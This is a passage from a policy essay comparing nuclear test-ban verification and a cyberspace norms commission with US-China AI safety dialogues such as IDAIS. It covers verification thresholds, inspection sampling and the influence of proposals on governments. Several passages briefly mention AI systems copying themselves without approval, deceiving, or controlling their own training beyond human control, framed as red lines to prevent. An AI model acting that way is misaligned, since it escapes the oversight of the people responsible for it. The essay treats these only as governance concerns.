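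On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the stations were meant to show that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban. The partners also wanted better data for estimating the size of tests, which an existing treaty limited to 150 kilotons.

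NRDC brought in seismologists from three American universities. They set up the first station in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that it was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. American and Soviet scientists ran the stations together.

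The team tested the equipment with chemical explosions. Physics Today (1989) printed a recording, made 650 km away, of an explosion of 10 tons, one fifteen-thousandth of the 150-kiloton limit. In September 1987 the partners set off three large chemical explosions to measure the stations' sensitivity and study how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region's rock. These were cooperative tests, with the time and place known beforehand. The tests showed that the stations were sensitive, but not that they could distinguish a hidden nuclear test from an earthquake.

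The Reagan administration, the main opponent of a test ban, wanted to keep testing and doubted that anyone could verify a ban well enough. The project was meant to address the doubt about verification. In *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a July 1986 news report, the Academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, says the project was non-governmental because Washington had made no such proposal. He adds that the Soviet authorities had allowed their scientists to work with the Americans independently.

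The project was unofficial mainly on the American side, because a Soviet scientist could not admit foreigners to a nuclear test area without the state's permission. It resembles today's US-China dialogues in this respect, and suggests that a partner close to the state can help when a project needs access to a closed site.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives international networks of scientists some of the credit for Soviet restraint on nuclear testing. He argues that because the Soviet system was so centralised, a few well-connected scientists could have a large effect once they had the leader's attention. Amramina and Pilipenko go further in a Russian history of the seismic project, arguing that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

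The NRDC project showed that foreign scientists could work near a nuclear test site, something the two governments had not achieved. It didn't produce a test ban, and its effect on later agreements is harder to establish. In 1988 the governments held their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues say this experiment helped advance arms control. The governments might have held it even without the NRDC project.

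The seismologists of 1986 also had an easier task than the Pugwash group. They needed permission to install some instruments, whereas the Pugwash group's black boxes were useful only if two governments agreed on stations, inspections and a treaty at once. Like the 1986 project, a joint AI pilot on a model with public weights wouldn't require either government to accept a limit first.

### What verification specialists add

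The IDAIS statements call for verification in general terms. Arms-control specialists would break that request into decisions that negotiators can debate. The nuclear examples below come from test-ban proposals of 1958 to 1963, several of which the governments never adopted.

| Decision | Nuclear example | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| What the agreement limits | Underground explosions above magnitude 4.75 | Training runs above a compute threshold |
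| What each side declares at the start | Test sites, which the other side could inspect a set number of times a year | Chips and data centres |
| How much monitors must catch, and how soon | 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more | Missing from the IDAIS statements |
| How inspectors get access without learning secrets | Sealed vaults visited by an international commission | A mutually verified data centre |
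| How the parties settle disputes | A control commission | Missing from the IDAIS statements |

Even the first decision can go wrong. In 1960 both governments were willing to use a threshold of magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with a nuclear explosion of about 20 kilotons. Later research related magnitude to yield, *Y*, in kilotons. For the Nevada test site, the threshold worked out at

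$$4.75 = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y, \quad Y \approx 10.6$$

and for the main Soviet site at

$$4.75 = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y, \quad Y \approx 2.5$$

A limit set at the same seismic magnitude would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones, because the rock was different. A compute threshold could also restrict one country more than the other. If Chinese developers learned to get the same performance from half the compute, an equal limit would let them train more capable models than their American competitors.

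Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting civilian material to weapons, have a more stable unit of measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. Critics argue that a skilled designer needs much less, but inspectors still have a defined amount to look for. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

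An AI counterpart would have to state an amount of computing and a time. Suppose the two governments wanted to prevent undeclared training runs of $10^{25}$ operations, the EU threshold, and gave inspectors 30 days to notice. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second for each H100 chip, a secret project that finished within those 30 days would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds})} \approx 9{,}600\ \text{chips}$$

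Inspectors would therefore have to notice about 9,600 missing chips within a month. The significant quantity would be about 960 chips with a threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, and about 96,000 with a threshold of $10^{26}$.

Unlike the 8 kg figure for plutonium, this one would shrink as chips and training methods improved. A developer could also use a tenth as many chips for ten months, so inspectors should count chip-hours rather than chips, about 7 million chip-hours in this example. The deadline matters more than it does for plutonium, because inspectors who find out late may still recover the metal, but a developer can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

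Specialists also work out how many items inspectors must sample. Suppose 5% of declared items, such as server racks or logged jobs, are in breach of an agreement. If inspectors choose items at random and always recognise a breach, the probability that 59 independent checks find at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%$$

Fifty-eight checks are slightly too few. Inspectors need fewer checks for a small group of sites, since they wouldn't inspect the same site twice. If 5 of 100 sites are in breach, 45 checks are enough.

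But 5% is a generous assumption. If one record in a thousand is a breach, as in the earlier example of falsified records, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. At the 5% rate, they need 119 checks instead of 59 if they recognise a breach only half the time. One secret training run might be a tiny share of a country's computing jobs, so random inspection is better at detecting widespread cheating than a single well-hidden project.

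Specialists can also limit what inspectors learn. The 1958 experts wanted to sample the air for radioactive debris without letting foreign aircraft fly freely over military sites. Under the plan negotiators eventually worked out, the aircraft would belong to the country they flew over, carry representatives of all the parties, and follow a route everyone knew beforehand. The mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose applies the same principle, with each side present and the host keeping control of its secrets.

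Resolving disputes was the least successful part of the nuclear work. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto. In 1959, experts who examined the same seismic data disagreed so thoroughly that they attached separate American, British and Soviet annexes to their report. American and Chinese experts could easily disagree in the same way about a strange reading from a power sensor, so an AI agreement should say in advance who settles such disputes and what happens in the meantime.

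### Who signed the AI statements

The lists that IDAIS published for its first four meetings give most signatories' posts. The count below puts each person in one category, using the first listed post that shows a field, and keeps that category for later meetings:

- "Technical" covers AI, computing and other sciences, including company research staff and heads of research organisations.
- "Governance" covers law, policy and international relations, as well as officials, standards bodies and people who run policy organisations or dialogues.
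- "Business" covers company executives and investors.
- "Unclear" means that the list shows no post, or a post without a field.

| Meeting | Technical | Governance | Business | Unclear | Total | Posts in treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Beijing 2024 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Venice 2024 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 31 | 0 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 0 |

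Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the four statements, and none is listed with a post in treaty verification. The lists mostly give current posts, so some signatories may have done such work before. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, for example, appears without a title.

Some of the other entries are debatable. Sana Khareghani used to run the British government's Office for AI but counts as technical because the list puts her AI professorship first. Xudong Pan counts as unclear even though he led the Fudan trials of self-copying. Moving a few people between columns wouldn't change the zeros in the last column.

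Several signatories have studied how to verify AI agreements. Robert Trager, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, co-wrote the Harack report. Saad Siddiqui, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, worked with Bucknall on where rivals could cooperate. Their research is valuable, but it is not the same as experience negotiating access to a foreign site or deciding whether a suspicious reading justifies an accusation.

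The share of technical signatories fell from 68% in Oxford to 44% in Shanghai. Venice had the most governance signatories and produced the most detailed proposals on verification. The mix of people may have helped, though four of the twelve worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organised the meeting, and the organisers had put verification on the agenda.

Ten of the twelve authors on the November 2026 joint verification paper (Shih and colleagues) signed none of the first four statements. The other two, Siddiqui and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, both count as governance specialists. The paper's web page doesn't list the authors' posts, so the same count isn't possible for the whole group. But the paper draws on lessons from past cooperation, which suggests that the dialogue's organisers now think the nuclear record is worth studying in detail.

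### Whether the specialists can join later

The organisers could reasonably reply that AI scientists had to be involved first, because an arms-control inspector cannot say which abilities make a model dangerous or whether a test for deception measures anything. If inspectors had joined the Oxford meeting in 2023, they might have spent three days designing checks for a limit that nobody had defined.

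The NRDC project supports this reply. An environmental group negotiated the agreement, and university seismologists had a station running six weeks later. The convener needed to know which specialists to call, but didn't need to be a seismologist. A similar step may be coming in AI. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan, Siddiqui discussed verification as a key issue. The summary of the interview recommends that AI research institutes work with national laboratories. Some U.S. national laboratories have worked on nuclear verification for decades.

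Inviting specialists early also carries less risk than one might expect. Guest and Williams include institutions modelled on the IAEA among the subjects that unofficial groups can discuss without revealing much about their countries' AI capabilities. A meeting could settle how many racks to inspect, or who would rule on a disputed result, without anyone describing an unreleased model.

The seismologists could join late partly because nuclear explosions are easy to detect from far away. When the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961, six stations of a new American network and one in Sweden recorded the tremor. An AI training run produces no such tremor, and although satellites can find a large data centre, they cannot show what its chips are doing.

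AI scientists cannot leave verification for later as safely as nuclear scientists could. When the comprehensive test ban failed, governments could fall back on a treaty covering only the tests they could detect from outside. The AI equivalent would be a limit on very large data centres, which would miss most of what the IDAIS signatories worry about. Verifying a limit on training runs, or a red line against self-copying, requires access from the beginning. If scientists choose a limit before working out how to verify it, they may choose one that no inspector could check without seeing a company's most valuable secrets.

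The specialists therefore don't need to help decide which dangers matter, but they should take part when the group chooses a threshold or calls a red line "verifiable". They should also come from both countries, because specialists make mistakes. In 1959 an American seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. His estimate strengthened the case against a test ban at a time when American and Soviet experts could not agree on how to read the data. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was close to zero.

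## A nongovernmental commission on cyberspace and the norms states took up

Between 2017 and 2019, a private group called the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace drafted eight norms, which are shared and usually non-binding rules of behaviour. It asked for a promise not to attack certain parts of the internet, and within a year France had put much of the wording into an international declaration. This was an easier request than that of the nuclear scientists, who needed governments to let foreign instruments onto their territory.

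### Who founded and paid for it

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace grew out of work by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. In 2015 HCSS ran a preparatory meeting for an international conference on cyberspace, and much of the conference's declaration drew on that meeting. HCSS then recruited Microsoft, the Internet Society and the Dutch foreign ministry as the commission's initial funders. France's foreign ministry and Singapore's cybersecurity agency also became partners, and the Swiss, Estonian and Japanese governments were sponsors, according to the commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019).

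Calling the commission "nongovernmental" overstates its independence, since it received a lot of government money. Its chairs called it a civil society initiative, but Joseph Nye, a member, wrote in The Strategist's *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (2019) that the Dutch government had originally convened it.

The commission had 28 members from 16 countries, including nine Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. Its final co-chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. Other members came from technology companies, human rights work and the organisations that run the internet. Some had negotiated on cyber issues for their governments, so they knew how to write a text that diplomats could use.

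The members wrote the norms before working out the theory behind them. They commissioned more than 20 studies, asked for public comments and met alongside conferences that officials were already attending. They published norms as they finished them, which gave governments text to use well before the final report in November 2019.

| Norm, in brief | First published | Closest commitment in the Paris Call of November 2018 |
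|---|---|---|
| Do not damage the public core of the internet | November 2017 | Almost the same words |
| Do not disrupt the technical infrastructure of elections | May 2018 | Strengthen capacity to prevent foreign interference |
| Do not tamper with products before release | November 2018 | Strengthen security throughout the supply chain |
| Do not take over the public's devices to form botnets | November 2018 | Nothing specific |
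| States should have a process for disclosing software flaws they know about | November 2018 | Nothing on flaws that governments keep secret |
| Developers should reduce and fix flaws | November 2018 | Strengthen the security of products |
| States should ensure basic cyber hygiene | November 2018 | Support "advanced cyber hygiene" |
| Private actors should not carry out offensive cyber operations | November 2018 | Take steps to prevent private "hacking-back" |

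The Paris Call is a declaration that the French government organised and published on 12 November 2018. The commission released its last six norms the same month, so their resemblance to the French text doesn't show who influenced whom. The commission had already published its norm on the public core a year earlier.

### The public core, from New Delhi to New York

The public core is the shared infrastructure that keeps the internet running. It includes the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address, and the routing system, through which networks exchange information about where to send data. Damage to either could disconnect millions of people who have nothing to do with a conflict.

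Under the commission's norm, governments and private actors "should neither conduct nor knowingly allow" activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general ..." of this machinery. The wording closely follows a norm that governments had already accepted. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on 11 norms, including one that a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" unlawful cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The commission's members thought this left a gap, because many people take critical infrastructure to mean services such as power and banking.

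The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace interpreted "general availability" to mean that a breach must substantially affect the general population, so a state could support the norm and still carry out narrower operations. But its definition of the core was very broad. According to *Global Commission Proposes Definition of the Public Core of the Internet*, the definition began with a survey asking experts to score types of infrastructure from zero to ten. By 2019 it covered undersea cables, data centres and even password managers.

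The French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call* repeats 18 consecutive words of the norm but changes the verb, so that signatories affirm their willingness to work together to "prevent" the damage. The commission had asked governments to restrain themselves, but a Paris signatory could read the commitment as being about others' attacks. Fortune (2018) reported that China and Russia were not among the backers at the launch. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* later counted 79 states and 688 companies as signatories.

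The public core entered binding law in April 2019 through Article 5 of the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the task of helping governments develop policies to sustain the "general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". The article doesn't prohibit attacks on the public core, and the Act doesn't affect member states' powers over defence and national security. The Act's introductory text lists some of the protocols legislators had in mind, but not cables or data centres.

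Two UN groups were working on state behaviour in cyberspace at the time. The expert group had failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the next year the UN set up an open-ended group for all members alongside a new expert group of 25, according to ICT4Peace (2021). In March 2021 the open-ended group adopted a report in which states agreed on "endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". That passage does not use the phrase "public core". The report also says that norms do not seek to prohibit action otherwise consistent with international law. The commission's 2017 draft had a similar reservation, "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which its members later removed.

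The expert group reported in July 2021. In its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021), the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace welcomed both UN reports as endorsing fundamental components of its norm. It also acknowledged that the UN groups had applied "availability and integrity" to critical information infrastructure and not to the public core by name.

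| Part of the norm | Paris Call, 2018 | EU Act, 2019 | UN reports, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term "public core" | Survived | Survived | Disappeared from the agreed wording |
| "General availability or integrity" | Survived | Survived | Survived, with "and" for "or" |
| Duty not to cause damage | Softened to cooperation on prevention | Disappeared; ENISA advises on policy | Softened to "endeavouring to ensure" in the open-ended group's text |
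| "Intentionally and substantially" | Survived | Disappeared | Disappeared from the open-ended group's text |
| Definition of what is protected | Disappeared | Softened to examples | Folded into critical information infrastructure |
| Legal force (the norm had none) | None | Binding, but only as a task for ENISA | None |

Every text mentions keeping the internet available, but none of the quoted passages states as plainly as the commission did that governments must not damage it themselves.

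### The norm on secret software flaws

The commission's fifth norm had less success. When an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into phones. The commission wanted every state to have a public procedure for making this choice, with a presumption in favour of disclosure.

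This was a practical idea, since the United States had recently published a new version of its own procedure and other countries were considering one. But the Paris Call only encourages coordinated disclosure in general, and under the EU Act ENISA helps governments with disclosure policies "on a voluntary basis". Neither text includes a presumption that governments should disclose flaws their own agencies have found.

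The most likely reason is that the norm on the public core asks governments to give up less. A government that promises not to wreck the public core gives up an attack that would probably hurt its own economy too. A government that discloses flaws by default loses tools its agencies are using, and its adversaries' phones get fixed along with everyone else's. It also has to set up a procedure and publish the rules, while the norm on the public core requires no action.

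The norm on flaws was the more specific of the two, so vagueness doesn't explain the difference. Anybody can check whether a government has published a procedure, although its decisions on particular flaws would probably stay secret. *Advancing Cyberstability* describes a trade-off between precise norms, which make consensus harder, and vague ones, which give too little guidance. The AI scientists' proposals need more detail before an official can use them, but this comparison suggests that detail won't be enough if a proposal requires governments to give up something they value.

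### How much credit the commission deserves

Of the four tests for claims of influence, the evidence for the commission is strongest on matching wording. Eighteen identical words are far stronger evidence than a general phrase such as "human control" in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The timing also fits, at least for the sentence with the matching words.

The commission credits the idea to a 2006 charter by the Association for Progressive Communications and a 2015 book by the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders, *The Public Core of the Internet*. Strategic Study India's *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (2017) traces the norm to the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government. EU legislators also described the public core as a "global public good", a phrase that isn't in the commission's norm and may come from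 the earlier Dutch work.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace had many ways to reach governments. The French foreign ministry supported the commission and organised the Paris Call. Marietje Schaake, a commission member, sat in the European Parliament while it was considering the Cybersecurity Act. Switzerland sponsored the commission, and a Swiss ambassador, Jürg Lauber, chaired the open-ended UN group. David Koh, who headed the Singaporean agency that supported the commission, chaired that group's meeting with companies and civil society, and the commission thanked him for it.

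These connections make the commission's influence plausible, but it is hard to separate from the governments' own preferences. The Dutch government could have taken its advisers' idea to the UN without the commission. The commission probably added a finished sentence that Chinese, Russian and American members had worked on, so another government could adopt it without seeming to follow the Dutch. Pugwash may have done something similar for the black boxes in 1962.

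There is strong evidence that the commission supplied the Paris Call's wording. The Paris Call's website names the commission as the most notable of the groups that proposed such a norm. The EastWest Institute's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* also credits the commission for the passage in the EU Act, but the institute helped run the commission, so it is not a neutral source. At the UN, 18 of 49 state comments on a 2020 draft referred directly or indirectly to the public core. These comments show that the idea had reached governments, but not how it reached them.

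The public core norm is the commission's most successful proposal, and most similar proposals probably do worse. Digital Watch's *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework* records that various organisations had proposed about 150 draft norms by then.

### Whether states have kept the norm

Nobody seems to have a complete enough record to tell whether states follow the norms. In 2019 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace described reporting on violations as "anecdotal rather than comprehensive" and called for independent organisations to collect it systematically. The commission's secretariat closed after December 2021, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*.

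The commission's 2021 statement gives four examples, from 2011 to 2019, of the kind of interference the commission meant, and attributes the vast majority of past cases to state-backed or state-affiliated groups. Two of the examples, the DNSpionage campaign and an attack on the Swedish internet company Netnod, took place between November 2018 and January 2019, around the time of the Paris Call and just after it. The statement presents them as signs of how much disruption such attacks could cause, so whether either did "substantial" damage is debatable.

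Better monitoring would settle only part of such a dispute. Suppose a telecoms company announces false routes and half of a neighbouring country loses its internet connection for two hours. Outside engineers could see the outage and probably identify the network responsible, but not whether a government had ordered it or an employee had made a mistake. The accused government could also argue that two hours is not substantial and that half of one country is not general.

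The internet has kept working, but this is weak evidence that the norm works, because governments had good reasons not to break the internet anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that the open-ended group's report left the world without accountability or adequate safeguards for civilians and critical infrastructure. The UN talks continued. A second open-ended group finished in July 2025, and states agreed to set up a directory of government contacts and a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026).

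Russia used the commission's term in a September 2021 paper for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which argued that states must guarantee the stability of the public core. The commission objected that states were the main threat to it, and that engineers and private organisations were already looking after it well. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act that keeps ENISA's task but adds that the agency should respect existing internet governance, in which non-state bodies have a large role.

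### What an AI dialogue could copy

The commission's drafting is the easiest thing for the scientist dialogues to copy. Its norm specifies who must refrain from what, whereas the Beijing red lines list things "no AI system" should do or be able to do, leaving diplomats to work out who must prevent them. A hypothetical alternative is that states should not knowingly allow developers on their territory to release a model that can copy itself without human approval. This still needs a test and a threshold, but a government could put it into a draft resolution now.

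IDAIS already has some access to governments through participants who advise them, and its private funding probably makes it more independent than the commission was. The disadvantage of private funding is that no foreign ministry has paid for a text and is waiting to use it.

The commission also had good timing, because two UN groups needed language that states could agree on. AI red lines have no equivalent UN group yet, since neither the Global Call for AI Red Lines nor the leaders' call of September 2026 appears to have led to UN negotiations. The Global Mechanism might discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks, which fall within its subject, but self-copying or deception by AI systems would fit less easily.

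States comply with the norm on the public core by not attacking it, and a serious breach would cause failures that outsiders can see. The biggest difference with AI is that a developer can cross a red line on self-copying inside its own building without any outward sign. The commission never had to persuade a government to admit inspectors or reveal what a laboratory was building, so its success is little reason to expect states to accept registers, chip checks or foreign tests of their models.

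The AI proposal most like the commission's norm is the digital-economy dialogue's recommendation against cyberattacks on AI data centres. The commission's definition of the public core already includes data centres, but an attack on a single AI site would rarely affect the internet's general availability, so the two governments would need a separate provision. They could agree to one without allowing inspections.

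## Whether AI proposals from the dialogues have reached governments

No proposal from the AI dialogues appears to have succeeded as clearly as a cyberspace norm whose 18 words reappeared in the Paris Call. The proposals could still have reached governments in less visible ways, since participants brief officials and some advise or join governments. Participants can also offer definitions to technical standards bodies or take an idea to the United Nations.

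The best-documented American case is about military talks, not AI. China cut off direct talks between the two armed forces after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, recalls that she and her colleagues used Track II dialogues to float ideas about what the talks might cover and at what level. They then took the ideas back to formal channels and negotiated, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

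In this case, an official describes using a trial balloon herself, and the AI cases lack that kind of evidence. It was also an easy case, because the governments were restarting something they had done before. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of Track II talks, but he has taken part in such talks himself.

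### Briefing Chinese officials

IDAIS participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in March 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. This is weak evidence of support, because an official who disliked the red lines had little reason to say so to famous visitors.

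Four months later, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews. But the official explanation of the goal mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is among the IDAIS red lines. If the briefing influenced the decision, it probably did so by adding to the general sense that AI safety mattered.

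The scientists had better access to officials in Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member top leadership group. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed that year's IDAIS statement, also met a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the official summaries of the two meetings do not specify which risks the participants discussed.

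That week the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Several resemble IDAIS proposals: emergency response, sharing information about threats, more spending on safety research, and shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. The dialogue ended on 25 July and the conference opened the next day, so the planners are very unlikely to have drawn on the Shanghai statement. They could have used the 2024 Venice statement, but the shared terms are too general to show that they did. The plan also came out under the conference's name instead of the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out.

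### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Participants in the dialogues achieved more by building an institution. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a research network called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

Singer and colleagues trace the origins of China's AI safety association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2023 some of them signed international statements, including the first IDAIS statement. That November, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference responded enthusiastically when the US-based researcher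 Max Tegmark brought up a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become one, and some set up websites that claimed the role. The association included many of the leading institutions, so the government didn't have to choose a winner.

Several of the association's main figures had been involved in the dialogues. Yao co-founded IDAIS. Xue Lan, who signed several IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying leads the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings. She announced the association in Paris, although its website does not mention her.

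The association's wording also resembles that of IDAIS. In the English version of a document for the launch, the association's backers call for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS had listed red lines in Beijing and added early-warning thresholds in Venice, five months before the launch. The timing, the wording and the contact between the people involved are all consistent with the dialogues having influenced the association.

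Two details weaken the match. The Chinese version of the document mentions red lines but no thresholds, and it calls only for early warning about such systems, which a written report could satisfy. The dialogues may also have adopted the idea of a warning level rather than originated it. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggested yellow warning lines alongside red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting.

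IDAIS is also not the most likely source of the plan for a national institute. The British and American institutes already existed when the Venice signatories proposed linking national safety authorities, and Chinese experts openly wanted an equivalent. The dialogue more likely supplied some of the plan's vocabulary and gave the Chinese experts foreign colleagues who took them seriously.

The association also has limited powers. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Some of its members test AI models, but the association does not. In July, an official from China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed that it had government support. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. If so, the experts gained an official platform for their ideas with very little commitment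 from the government.

Companies may have been easier to influence than governments. Zhipu's chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the safety commitments AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing, and his company joined the commitments in 2025. But these executives may already have been sympathetic, which would explain both the meetings and the signatures.

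A Chinese industry alliance working under a government ministry then produced its own version, which had 22 signatories by July 2025. But this version grew out of a summit of governments, and the companies promised to test their models and set up safety teams without accepting the IDAIS red lines.

### Whether the ideas reached China's leaders

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may be influencing the leadership.

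They may be right, but a different expert, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo. Zheng is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had not previously spoken in public about the safety of advanced AI. In July he warned that an AI system in charge of its own training could exceed human control. This is close to the concern behind the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but he could easily have reached it through his own research.

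Some participants had also promoted similar ideas in China before IDAIS existed. In 2019, Fu led work on a set of principles that included the idea that AI should be controllable. Xue chaired a science ministry advisory body that called in 2021 for AI to remain "always under human control". When a later Chinese document contains that phrase, it could have come from earlier Chinese policy rather than from an IDAIS statement. The more distinctive IDAIS proposals, such as a safety case or a shutdown of every copy of a model, would be better evidence of influence, but neither the Politburo summary nor Concordia AI's list of the action plan's safety proposals includes them.

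### Separate circles in Washington

Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that in the United States, the people who attend Track II dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. Private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the dialogues. Think tanks with government contracts and donors close to the defence industry produce much of the research behind American policy, and they concentrate on staying ahead of China.

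This describes IDAIS better than it does the Brookings dialogue. Hass, Kahl and Edelman all worked in government, and Beran, who used Track II while in office, is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Washington's circles do overlap, but largely through former officials, whose influence depends on who is in power. Beran could take an idea from a dialogue to a negotiation because she worked for a president who wanted to resume the military talks.

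The Trump administration has been less receptive. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The US government has also restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of AI, a member of the Chinese association that hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two leaders had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But Trump soon rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

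The most promising American parallel concerns model testing. Delegates to the digital-economy dialogue recommended official talks on compatible testing methods. About a year later, Bessent told the dialogue's American convener that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices. He may have chosen that audience simply because it was interested in China. The delegates also weren't the only possible source, since the Shanghai action plan had called for mutually recognised tests three months before they met.

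The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a broad AI safety bill in Congress, seems to have been influenced more by the announcement of an AI model than by dialogues between Chinese and American scientists. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated the bill. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its hacking abilities, motivated her to support this one.

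Presenting dialogue as a source of information could interest a sceptical administration. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that official safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Li makes the same case for Track II and wants Congress to invite participants to brief it. But if Chinese participants hear that Congress regards the meetings as a source of intelligence, they will probably say less.

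### Standards bodies and the United Nations

Li also proposes appointing people to connect the dialogues with standards bodies, specifically the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Chinese counterpart, TC260. Even without a treaty or a summit, a definition in a technical standard can affect how companies test their models. Li considers the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary more precise than any American government text on AI terms, but says there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into NIST's work.

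A liaison would take few resources but might not be enough. An American official who adopted a definition written partly at Tsinghua would have to defend that choice under a policy of countering Chinese influence. NIST would probably find it easier to use the glossary as a guide to where the two countries' definitions differ, which is also its intended purpose.

Chinese experts have had good access to the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped build the association, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and has warned the Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The Shanghai action plan also supports a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance. But in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.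 The US government may therefore become less willing to accept a proposal once it reaches the UN with Chinese support.

Scientists have had more success with a report that governments commissioned. After the Bletchley summit, Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, another IDAIS founder, to lead the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Ya-Qin Zhang, also a founder, was a senior adviser, and Zeng served on its expert panel. The report gives governments a common source of evidence, but its purpose is to assess risks, so it is poorly suited to promoting proposals such as registration or inspections.

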